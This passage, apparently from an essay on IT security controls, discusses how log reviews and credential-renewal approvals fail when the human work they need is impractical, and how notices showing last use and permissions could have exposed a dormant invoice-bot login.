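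Controls that depend on regular human work can also fail because managers may drop a duty that nobody can perform, as GSA did with its monitoring rules. Before adding a weekly log review to its policy, the wholesaler should ask the person responsible to do one. If she cannot open the log, or needs two days to read it, the wholesaler can fix her access or narrow the review before anyone relies on it.

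Expiry dates and deletion delays need less regular attention, but they still require some human work. An owner who receives 40 renewal notices in a morning may approve them all without looking, just as people click through an agent's requests. The decision would be easier if each notice showed when the credential was last used and what permissions it actually has. With such a notice, the custodian of the invoice bot's account could have seen that nobody had used the login for a year and that it could still approve payments, even if she didn't recognise the account's name.
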